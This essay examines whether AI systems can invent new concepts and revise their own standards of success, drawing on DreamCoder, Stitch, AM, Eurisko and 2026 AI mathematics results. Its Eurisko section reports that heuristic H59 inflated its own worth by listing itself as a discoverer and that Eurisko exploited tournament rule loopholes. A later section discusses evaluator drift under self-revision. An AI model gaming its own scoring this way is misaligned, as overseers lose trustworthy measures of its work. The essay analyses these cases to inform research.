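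These functions are new primitives when judged by what a system can find within a budget, and DreamCoder found them without being told which functions to look for. Cao and Yang accept DreamCoder as a "bounded version" of concept invention, with the reservation that people supplied the formal language, the tasks and the test of success. This help was considerable in the physics experiment, where Ellis and colleagues chose the quantities and generated the data from known laws, so an inverse-square pattern was bound to recur. A physicist who doesn't yet know which quantities to measure has a much harder problem.

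DreamCoder also depends on tasks of graded difficulty. It can't abstract anything from a task it hasn't solved, so it would make no progress on a family consisting only of tasks like task 4.

### Stitch

The abstraction phase takes a lot of memory, and its memory use grows quickly with longer programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with Stitch, a tool that handles only this phase. Stitch finds functions that would shorten existing programs. It builds each candidate function piece by piece instead of rewriting the programs in every possible way.

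Bowers and colleagues illustrate it with three small programs. In ordinary notation, they contain these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

Stitch starts with an empty hole, which could stand for anything, and fills it in gradually. One partial candidate is "3 + ?", where the question mark is a hole. This matches four places in the programs, because the second program contains a smaller expression, 3 + x, inside the larger one. If Stitch fills the hole with a product, the candidate becomes "3 + a × b", which matches only three places but captures more of the expression at each one. It is the best function for these programs, which become shorter when they call it with different values of a and b.

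A good function has to be general enough to apply in many places and specific enough to replace a lot of code in each. Stitch measures a function's usefulness roughly as its size multiplied by the number of places where it applies.

Stitch has far too many candidates to complete them all, so it abandons most of them early. Filling in a hole can reduce the number of matching places but never increase it, and a function can save at most the size of the expression at each place. The four expressions that match "3 + ?" contain 7, 7, 7 and 3 symbols, so no function that begins this way can save more than 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more than a candidate's limit, it can drop that candidate and everything that might grow out of it without missing the best function.

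On DreamCoder's library-learning tasks, Stitch found libraries of similar quality 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and with about a hundredth of the memory. It also processed collections of a few hundred longer programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's algorithm could not handle even the simplest of these collections. When run repeatedly, Stitch builds new functions out of its earlier ones. It removes a bottleneck in turning solutions into concepts, but people or other systems must first write the programs that contain those solutions.

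### Libraries written by language models

Language models are good at finding solutions and can write functions and lemmas (small theorems used in proving larger ones) on request, so it seems natural to let them build their own libraries. LEGO-Prover, one such system, turns proofs in ordinary language into proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant. Its prover breaks a problem down, requests lemmas that might help, retrieves relevant ones from a store and writes the proof. Its evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and to make the stored ones more widely useful. The LEGO-Prover paper reports record results and credits the growing library.

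Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether LEGO-Prover reused the lemmas it had stored. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the system produced 189 successful proofs over three runs on a standard set of mathematical problems. The prompts contained 583 different stored lemmas. Thirteen of the proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared this way in more than one proof. One lemma's name also appeared in a second proof, in a faulty step that the system's correction software then replaced.

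The developers had suggested that lemmas might help as examples to adapt, even when the model doesn't copy them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of a lemma one would have to change to find it in a proof. Lemmas the prover had seen were more similar to at least one proof than unseen lemmas were, so it did adapt some of them. But they were no more likely to be similar to *two* proofs. These lemmas are like the fragment when task 1 is the only task, because the system adds a definition without reusing it across tasks.

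LEGO-Prover's apparent gains came from extra computing. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, it solved 29.3%, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library, when both had the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing. With equal computing budgets, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. With GPT-4o-mini on the full set, the simpler method solved 35.9% and LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%.

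The earlier paper *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) reports that reuse was also extremely rare in TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematical problems. The experiments again suggested that the improvement came mainly from other sources, such as models correcting their own mistakes and settling on answers that several attempts agree on.

These results count against LEGO-Prover and TroVE, but they are weak evidence about what language models can do in general. The models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and assorted mathematical problems may offer few lemmas worth reusing. LEGO-Prover also stores lemmas that a model *predicts* will be useful, whereas DreamCoder adds a function only after finding that it would shorten solutions it already has. It would be interesting to test a current model with DreamCoder's rule on tasks known to have a lot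 in common.

### AM and the help it had from Lisp

Long before language models, researchers had trouble working out why a concept-inventing program succeeded. Douglas Lenat wrote the program, AM (the Automated Mathematician), in the 1970s. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for proposing new concepts and deciding which were interesting. AM kept a list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the most promising first. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and arrived at the statement that every number can be split into primes in only one way.

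Ken Haase, who rebuilt much of this work at MIT, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1986) that AM got to numbers in roughly these steps.

1. AM had a definition of what it means for two lists to be equal.
2. It generalised this definition and obtained a new relation, "same size".
3. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to transform lists so that two lists have the same size exactly when their transformed versions are equal. It found one that replaces every item with the symbol T. A list of three different fruits becomes (T, T, T).
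4. AM treated lists made only of Ts as a new concept, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

A list of Ts is a tally, like marks on a stick. AM obtained addition and multiplication by applying its existing list operations to tallies. It later defined the prime numbers, restricted addition to primes, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

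AM appeared to reach number theory by inventing its own concepts, but the same approach mostly produced rubbish when Lenat built a successor, Eurisko, to invent new heuristics as well. Lenat's explanation in *EURISKO* (1983) is that AM made new mathematical concepts by modifying the small pieces of Lisp code that represented existing ones. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. Heuristics had no such close relationship to Lisp, so small changes to them were nearly always useless or worse.

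Deleting part of a definition can produce an important new concept, as in the step from "equal" to "same size". A Lisp definition of equality for lists might have three rules: two empty lists are equal, an empty list never equals a non-empty one, and two non-empty lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the words "their first items are equal and" turns this into a definition of "same size". A random deletion would rarely produce such a useful result in a language that stored lists as pictures or English sentences.

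In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown developed this diagnosis and asked where the meaning of such discoveries "really resides". If Lisp's designers had already arranged the language so that mathematical concepts lie close together, they deserve some of the credit for AM's concepts. DreamCoder has some of the same advantage, since it works on lists in a language closely related to Lisp.

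Haase thought the diagnosis was correct but incomplete. He pointed out that multiplication was only one small change away from AM's starting point, and "divisors of" only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was impressed instead that AM defined numbers and primes along the way and used them to decide where to look next. A good language can make useful concepts easy to reach, but a program still has to recognise and build on them.

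AM was also not very good at building on the concepts it invented. *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO* (Haase, 1987) reports that AM's CANONIZE operation worked only once, when it produced numbers. CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple ways of grouping lists, and the numbers it produced didn't have the kind of structure it could work on. Haase argued that a program like this can keep going only if the concepts it makes can be used to make more. DreamCoder meets this requirement because it can use each new function in its library in the same way as the old ones.

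Nobody properly tested how much of AM's success came from Lisp and how much from its heuristics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for this reason, despite its interesting behaviour. Lenat's trouble with Eurisko is evidence for the Lisp explanation, but heuristics differ from mathematics in many ways besides how they relate to Lisp. A cleaner experiment would have kept the same mathematics and heuristics and changed only how AM stored its concepts.

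### A model that has never met numbers

Cao and Yang propose a thought experiment that resembles AM's starting position. A model that has learned no mathematics and has no concept of number is shown scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number by itself and keep it for future use, and answer that no current system does this.

This experiment is hard to run on a language model. Even if we removed all the mathematics from its training text, the text would still mention pairs of shoes and people who married twice, and distinguish "chair" from "chairs". We could instead train a system only on pictures, but we would then have to decide what it must do to pass.

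One possible standard is whether the system has an internal feature that responds to five apples and five chairs but not to six of either. Such a feature would show that the system can detect "five", but not that it has a general concept of number, which also covers quantities it hasn't seen and allows addition.

Another test, asking whether there are as many cups as saucers on a table, doesn't require numbers, because the system can pair each cup with a saucer. AM's "same size" relation is enough for that. Numbers are more useful when the two collections are never in view together. If the saucers are in another room, the system has to take something with it that represents how many cups there are, such as a tally or a word. A good test could therefore be to show the system some cups, take them away, and ask it to pick out the same number of some unfamiliar object.

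The two repaired conditions, amortised compression and feasibility extension, also help here. A system that needs a separate label for every combination of 10 quantities and 50 kinds of object needs 500 labels. Separating quantity from kind reduces this to 60, which is an example of amortised compression. To test for feasibility extension, we could look for tasks that become possible only with the new concept, such as predicting the total number of objects when two groups that the system has never seen together are combined. We could also remove the concept and check whether the system gets worse at these tasks. Cao and Yang recommend this kind of removal test, partly because observers of AM were too ready to see new concepts in its output.

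AM would do quite well by some of these standards. It started without numbers, formed tallies, and used them to reach addition, multiplication and primes. It is more doubtful that it did so "by itself", because Lenat wrote the heuristic that produced the tallies, and he was the one who recognised them as numbers.

The hardest part of the test to settle is how much outside help to allow. Children learn to count from other people, so hardly anyone alive invented numbers alone. And if a system fails because people wrote its rule for forming concepts, then every trained system fails, including the ones Cao and Yang hope to see, which would be rewarded for useful new abstractions. A more reasonable standard would allow general rules for forming concepts but not rules that suit only the concept being tested. CANONIZE worked once and produced numbers, so it looks suspiciously specific. DreamCoder's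 rule is much more general, as it produced useful functions for lists, drawings, towers and physics. But DreamCoder already had 0, 1 and addition when it learned to calculate the length of a list, so it has not passed this test either.

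## Revising the standard of success

DreamCoder keeps a new function only if it shortens the programs found so far, a criterion its developers set in advance. Cao and Yang's verifier gap concerns concepts that such a rule could misjudge because their value shows only in later use. This is different from the more ordinary problem that some good tests are slow.

### Slow tests and missing tests

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers write down what would count as success, such as fewer deaths among patients who take the drug than among those who don't. They can then interpret the result without any new concepts, but it arrives too late to be much use for reinforcement learning. Developers can partly get around this delay by using a faster proxy that predicts the final result.

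Waiting doesn't help when the test is missing. Cao and Yang point out that the tasks that would justify a new concept may be impossible to state without it. For example, nobody could have set the task of finding the gene behind a disease before people had the concept of a gene, so no earlier test could have counted success at that task in the concept's favor.

### How physicists could judge entropy

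Cao and Yang count entropy among the concepts that mattered for more than doing well on an existing measure. The history only partly supports this.

The concept of entropy grew out of efforts to understand the efficiency of steam engines. The earliest engines turned about half a percent of their fuel's energy into useful work, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an ideal engine could get from heat. Clausius took up the subject in the 1850s and named entropy in 1865. A body's entropy rises by Q/T when it slowly takes in an amount of heat Q at absolute temperature T, and falls by Q/T when it slowly gives that heat out. The total entropy of an isolated system never falls.

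This rule limits every engine. Suppose an engine draws 600 joules of heat per cycle from a boiler at 600 kelvin, so the boiler loses 600/600 = 1 unit of entropy. The surroundings, at 300 kelvin, must gain at least 1 unit to compensate, which takes 300 joules of waste heat. That leaves at most 300 joules for work. Engineers could already measure heat, temperature and work before Clausius, so they could compare such limits with real engines. A filter that kept only concepts with a measurable payoff would therefore have kept entropy.

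The same filter might have rejected a concept that led to the law. In 1862, Clausius introduced "disgregation", the degree to which the molecules of a body are separated from one another. Nobody could observe disgregation directly, but it helped him arrive at his mathematical statement of the law.

Much of entropy's later value was also not apparent in 1865. In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with the number of molecular arrangements that look the same from outside. On his account, heat can flow from a cold body to a hot one, but for everyday objects this is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. Physicists who accepted this had to allow that a law of nature may hold with overwhelming probability instead of without exception, so they changed their standard for laws as well as their concepts. In 1948, Claude Shannon used a formula of the same form to measure the information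 in messages, a use that no test written in 1865 could have included.

Existing standards were therefore good enough to justify keeping the concept of entropy, but not to estimate how valuable it would become. A system that invents concepts could also get by with some early sign that a concept is valuable. The verifier gap is most serious for concepts like disgregation, where there is little to measure at first.

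### What Lean's kernel can judge

In mathematics, one part of the standard, correctness, doesn't have to change when someone defines a new concept. Suppose a Lean user defines a number as perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Lean's kernel checks that the definition is well formed, and then checks theorems about perfect numbers by the same rules as any other theorem. Its developers didn't have to write any rules about perfect numbers, so for correctness, the kernel is a counterexample to Cao and Yang's claim that a fixed evaluator cannot score objects that it was never designed to represent.

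The kernel can check proofs about a concept, but it can't judge whether the concept is worth studying. Suppose the user also calls a number "striped" if its digits add up to 17. Striped numbers probably have no theory worth reading, whereas perfect numbers have a rich one. Euclid proved that 2ⁿ⁻¹(2ⁿ − 1) is perfect whenever 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, and Euler proved that every even perfect number has this form. The kernel accepts correct proofs about either kind of number.

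The kernel also accepts definitions that don't capture what their author meant. If a user defines a prime as a number greater than 1 with no divisors, forgetting to exclude 1 and the number itself, no number fits the definition. The kernel will then accept proofs that every such "prime" is even and that every such "prime" is odd. Subtraction can cause a subtler mistake. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem containing a − b may be correct but differ from what its author intended. Users catch these errors by trying to prove simple facts that ought to hold, such as that 7 is prime. A program could run the same checks, but somebody has to supply the examples.

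If developers train a system only on the kernel's verdicts, the system gets credit for a definition only when the definition helps prove a theorem that was already a target. To reward good definitions more directly, developers need a measure of worth that also works for concepts nobody has thought of yet.

### Compression progress

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a measure of this kind. His agent stores everything it has observed and done, and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces this history. It gets a reward whenever learning makes the program shorter:

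reward = C(old program, h) − C(new program, h)

Here h is the history so far, and C is the length in bits of a program that reproduces it. Copying the whole history into the program saves nothing, because the copy counts towards the length. The old and new programs must reproduce the same history. If we measured the old program on a noisy day and the new one on a day spent in the dark, C would fall without any learning.

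If a predictor gives an event probability p, the event can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction allows better compression. Language-model training penalizes the same quantity, in different units. Schmidhuber's proposal differs from next-token training because it rewards improvement in prediction rather than good prediction itself.

His examples of boring data are a dark room and a screen of white noise. The dark room is completely predictable, and the noise is completely unpredictable, but neither leaves anything to learn. The difference shows up if an agent observes 1,000 binary digits (the numbers are illustrative):

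| Observation | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, as the agent already expects | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A 40-digit block repeated 25 times | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

An agent that sought surprise would watch the coin tosses forever, because they never become less surprising, whereas one that seeks compression progress turns to the repeating block and loses interest once it has learned the pattern. The second agent then has to use reinforcement learning to find actions that lead to more progress. This is difficult because the reward may come long after the action and shrinks as the agent learns.

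The compression measure can reward a change of concepts. Schmidhuber describes Newton's law of gravity as a short piece of code that greatly compresses observations of falling objects. Einstein's theory, which uses different concepts, allowed further compression by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

However, the measure itself never changes. Cao and Yang consider this kind of curiosity the closest existing framework to one that values new representations, but they object that it can evaluate a concept only by the agent's current experience and notion of what is compressible. It also rewards a pattern in wallpaper as much as a pattern in the spread of a disease if both save the same number of bits. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its other goals, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

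The result also depends on how well the agent learns. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so the agent can only compare the programs it finds. A regularity it can't learn gives no more reward than noise, however important it might be to a better learner.

### Eurisko's self-awarded credit

Eurisko, the successor to AM, could change some of the parts of itself that scored its own ideas. Each of its concepts and heuristics had a number called Worth, which rose or fell with experience up to a maximum of about 1,000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that in the war game Traveller, the Worth of the "energy gun" started at 500 and eventually dropped to 100.

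One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why its worth was so high. He eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to build, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have changed the safeguards too. Lenat put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

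Some of Eurisko's revisions were sound. Eurisko once generalised a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for whether it might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never to make this replacement in a heuristic's conditions. It predicted that most of these rules would be too broad, so it followed each one only with some probability and recorded the results. Eurisko ended up keeping one rule and a variant of another.

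In Traveller, one fleet had to defeat another under fixed rules, so H59 could not rewrite the standard of success. After about 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet that won the 1981 tournament, although Lenat had removed bad heuristics by hand about every 12 hours and claimed about 60% of the credit. Much of its success came from loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough people to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules for later tournaments to remove the weaknesses Eurisko had exploited. People, rather than Eurisko, noticed that the test no longer measured good fleet design and revised it.

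### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates part of that revision by searching for better agents and better evaluators at the same time. It edits the code and instructions that surround a language model, not the model's weights. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful, and to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

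The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the work that needs a learned judge, such as proofs or scientific papers.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. For proofs, these are grades from human markers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it has a better score on the anchor.
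4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It grades old agents again only when the search returns to them.

For the score in step 3, the system estimates a range for an evaluator's true success rate and uses the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one with 85 out of 100 scores about 0.78, so the evaluator with the longer record ranks higher despite its lower raw success rate.

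When old scores were erased, replacing the evaluator changed the ranking of agents, which never returned to its old order. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking stayed nearly the same, so the new evaluator had little effect on the search.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, the agents used GPT-6 Astra. The new system's best programming agent passed 82.1% of the 28 tasks that the search had never seen, against 75.0% for the comparison, a difference of about two tasks. On Polyglot, an easier set with 166 unseen tasks, the result was 71.7% against 69.9%. On both sets, executable tests scored the agents, and the evolved code reviewer only provided an additional signal.

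Scientific papers had no such test. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writing agent. On average, they accepted 40.5% of the papers from the new system's best writer and 21.8% from the comparison writer. All four preferred the new writer, but one accepted 5% of its papers and another accepted 86%. No human reviewer saw the papers, so it isn't clear which of the four, if any, had the right standard.

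One intervention changed the standard itself. The comparison system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In the new system, each time a reviewer was replaced, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. It was 80% accurate on the anchor, which was lower than the more lenient reviewer's accuracy. Equal acceptance rates are an improvement only if the two groups of papers were about equally good, which nobody checked. The researchers, not the system, also decided that reviewers should be harsher on AI-written papers.

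The evolved proof grader is a better example of a system making new criteria. It writes its own list of milestones for marking a proof, and it matched the human grades better than the other graders in the comparison did. The milestones are new, but the system kept the grader because it agreed with marks people had already given. Cao and Yang seem right to call the Red Queen machine a partial exception to their claim that current systems work with fixed standards.

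### By what standard?

There may be a reason in principle why such exceptions are only partial. Suppose a system replaces standard A with standard B because B does better by standard C. Then C really governs the system, and C hasn't changed. If the system can also revise C, it needs another standard to do that, and so on without end. If B can be justified by B alone, any standard could replace any other. The ancient Greek sceptics raised a similar problem about how to choose a test of truth.

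This objection applies to people as much as to machines, and people have revised their standards without an infinite series of further ones. They usually change one standard while leaving others in place. In 1572, the Italian mathematician Rafael Bombelli studied the equation x³ = 15x + 4. The standard formula for such equations gives a sum of two cube roots:

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

√−121 made no sense by the standards of the time. Bombelli calculated with it anyway, found that the two cube roots were 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and added them to get 4. Anyone could check this answer with ordinary arithmetic, because 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 both equal 64. The new numbers violated one old standard, but the answer they gave met another, which Bombelli could not change.

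The same approach can work for an AI system. Researchers can run two searches with equal budgets, one under the old standard and one under the new, and compare the results on tasks that neither search has used. They can also run a removal test like the one for concepts. When Iacob and colleagues scored their proof-writing agent with a panel of three graders, it averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a system that people had engineered for Olympiad problems. Without their own evolved grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the advantage disappeared. The agent still beat the one from the search with fixed evaluators, which averaged 3.60. All these comparisons are highly uncertain because there were only 20 problems.

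A concept's later use can provide evidence of its value that no test available at the start could, but only if the system keeps the concept long enough. Cao and Yang suggest populations of exploring agents that keep apparently useless concepts for a while, as human researchers do by following different interests. But keeping every concept slows down every search. Records of use can also mislead. H59 had an excellent record, but Eurisko's real discoveries didn't depend on it, which a test that removed it would have shown.

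All of these methods need evidence that the new standard doesn't control. Ordinary calculation can provide it in mathematics, and experiments can provide it in physics. A simulator is a poorer source because it contains only what its builders already knew. Lenat observes that a program that learns from a simulator of Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. For a question such as which of two papers is more worth publishing, there may be no independent result to check the standard against.

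### Drift

Cao and Yang warn that a system able to revise its own evaluators may drift from its original objectives, exploit the signals that stand in for them, or create harmful concepts. Small changes can add up to drift even without a cheat like H59. Suppose each new evaluator must agree with the previous one in 95% of cases. After ten replacements, the latest evaluator could disagree with the original in as many as half.

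The anchor in the Red Queen machine guards against this, because every rival faces the same examples with the same labels. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that each estimate of Q is off by at most η. The system chooses the evaluator with the higher estimate, so at worst it has overestimated the new one by η and underestimated the old one by η. It follows that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

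If estimates are off by no more than 3 percentage points, a replacement can score at most 6 points lower on the anchor than the grader it replaces. This limit does not apply to cases that the anchor leaves out. For example, a grader might keep its score on Olympiad proofs while getting worse at judging proofs in research mathematics.

The anchor also prevents some good revisions. If its labels came from mathematicians who believed that numbers only count things, a system that had to match those labels would keep rejecting −2. A system that could change the labels might accept −2, but it might also abandon standards that people still want. Its score on the old labels would fall in either case. Cao and Yang want any such system to have human oversight, external validation and limits on self-modification from the start. They consider how to design these constraints an open problem, no less important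 than the capability itself.

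## What AI mathematics shows about new concepts

The famous mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 didn't require anyone to change a standard of success. People had posed the questions, in one case more than 150 years earlier, and people or proof checkers judged the answers by the usual rules. To that extent, the results support step 1 of the argument, that current successes come from searching within a frame that people supplied.

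But a mathematician can create a new concept while answering an old question. Évariste Galois did so around 1830. He wanted to know which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written using roots, and he found out by studying groups of permutations of the solutions. Algebraists now use groups throughout their field. So it matters whether any of the solutions from 2026 contains a concept that other people have since used.

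### Counterexamples to old conjectures

In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If we shrink the grid until five steps make one unit, each such point has twelve neighbours at that distance, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². The total rises to about 6n. Other grids give even more pairs, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, when n is large enough, no arrangement has more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

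According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI reported an infinite family of arrangements with "a polynomial improvement" over the best existing ones. This means the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, which contradicts the conjecture. The model produced the arrangements, but people supplied the question and all the terms in it.

Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture concerns maps that turn several numbers into several others by polynomial formulas. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks areas near each point, and in this example it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map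 undoes the original. To refute it, one needs a polynomial map with such a determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. Anyone can then confirm the refutation by direct calculation, using only concepts already in the conjecture.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses two of them, one of which is the first construction of a group that isn't sofic. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes, while keeping different elements distinct.

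The other result is about colourings. If the link between each pair of people in a group is given one of k colours, and the group is large enough, there must be three people with all three links between them the same colour. With two colours, 6 people are enough, and with three colours, 17 are. OpenAI's model proved that the number of people required grows faster than exponentially in k. Such a proof needs colourings of larger and larger groups in which no three people are linked by a single colour. Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in this area, had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

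All four of these results are counterexamples, and Gowers observed in August that this was true of almost all the most famous problems that language models had solved. He was wary of building a theory on this pattern, partly because "counterexample" is hard to define. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. We could say he refuted the claim that exceptions go on forever, and that his counterexample was a number N beyond which there are none. But Vinogradov would not have searched for N. He would have tried to show that a typical large number is a sum of three primes, and obtained N at the end. Gowers therefore thinks a theory about counterexamples has to consider which object in a statement is the interesting one to look for.

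He also asks why language models would be especially good at finding counterexamples. One possible reason, unrelated to concepts, is that a system trying hard to disprove a popular conjecture is searching where few people have looked. Mathematicians spend little time looking for things they believe don't exist, and they widely believed the conjectures about unit distances and Jacobians. Quanta Magazine describes an object, publicised by Alpöge, that mathematicians may have missed because an influential 1996 paper had claimed it couldn't exist.

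A counterexample is an object that fits existing definitions, so these results are mostly evidence for step 1. They may still lead people to new concepts later. Euler stated that a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with a square cross-section gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians responded to such cases by refining the concept of a polyhedron, and eventually by classifying shapes according to their holes. Group theorists might respond similarly to the non-sofic group, but they have known about it only since August.

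Some mathematicians have described the models' ideas as new. One quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge took the unit distance result as proof that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". In a test that Gowers reported in May, a junior researcher called a model's key idea "completely original". Such judgements depend on how well the person making them knows the literature, as the episode with GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems showed. An original idea also need not be a new primitive, just as a chess player can find a move that nobody has considered without adding a piece to the game.

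Gowers also argued in August that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced much more of a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI released 706 results. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, just under half of OpenAI's hundreds of results this year came with Lean proofs, and few people, if any, fully understand them. These results have weakened Gowers's argument about what models cannot do, but it is hard to find new concepts in papers that so few people fully understand.

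### The fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth under these equations always stays smooth or can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. In September, OpenAI released a proof that around 10,000 of its AI agents had produced. Almost a month later, mathematicians were still trying to work out whether it was correct and whether it added anything to human understanding, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*.

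In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced that the equations can break down even when no outside force drives the fluid. Pagel notes that this would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. In both cases, people supplied the equations and the definition of a breakdown, so a flow that breaks down is a new object that fits existing definitions.

Credit for the work is in dispute. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI drew criticism in September for allegedly bullying Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on a rival proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* describes a race with leaks and double-dealing. Such disputes make step 1 harder to test, because showing that a system came up with an idea requires a record of who proposed what and when, which companies competing for a famous prize have little reason to publish.

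### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero determine how the primes are distributed. His 1859 hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part ½. If so, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is off by at most about √x, ignoring a slowly growing factor.

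OpenAI had published a weaker result a few weeks before Alpöge's announcement. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that one of its manuscripts claims no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another gives a limit of 11/12. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. A limit of 7/8 allows an estimate of that count to be wrong by roughly 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10¹². The mathematician Alexander Dunn, who believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, had developed some of its techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł. This is a fairly clear case of a model building on methods people already had. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that the proof uses many things that people had "toyed with" but never put together.

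Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was released on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments in the code. The archive also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on.

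The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day. According to Mint (2026), they ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Mint quotes Alpöge as admitting that he was presenting a complete argument before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

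### Stepanov's method and its new relative

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes long extracts from Alpöge's note that give some idea of how the proof works and who contributed what. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's argument uses the fact that a polynomial has a limited number of zeros. The polynomial (x − 2)³ is zero only at 2, but that zero counts three times, so it has multiplicity 3. Counted this way, a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. Suppose we want to show that some set of N points is small. If we can construct a polynomial of degree d that has a zero of multiplicity at least m at every one of these points, then

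mN ≤ d, and so N ≤ d/m.

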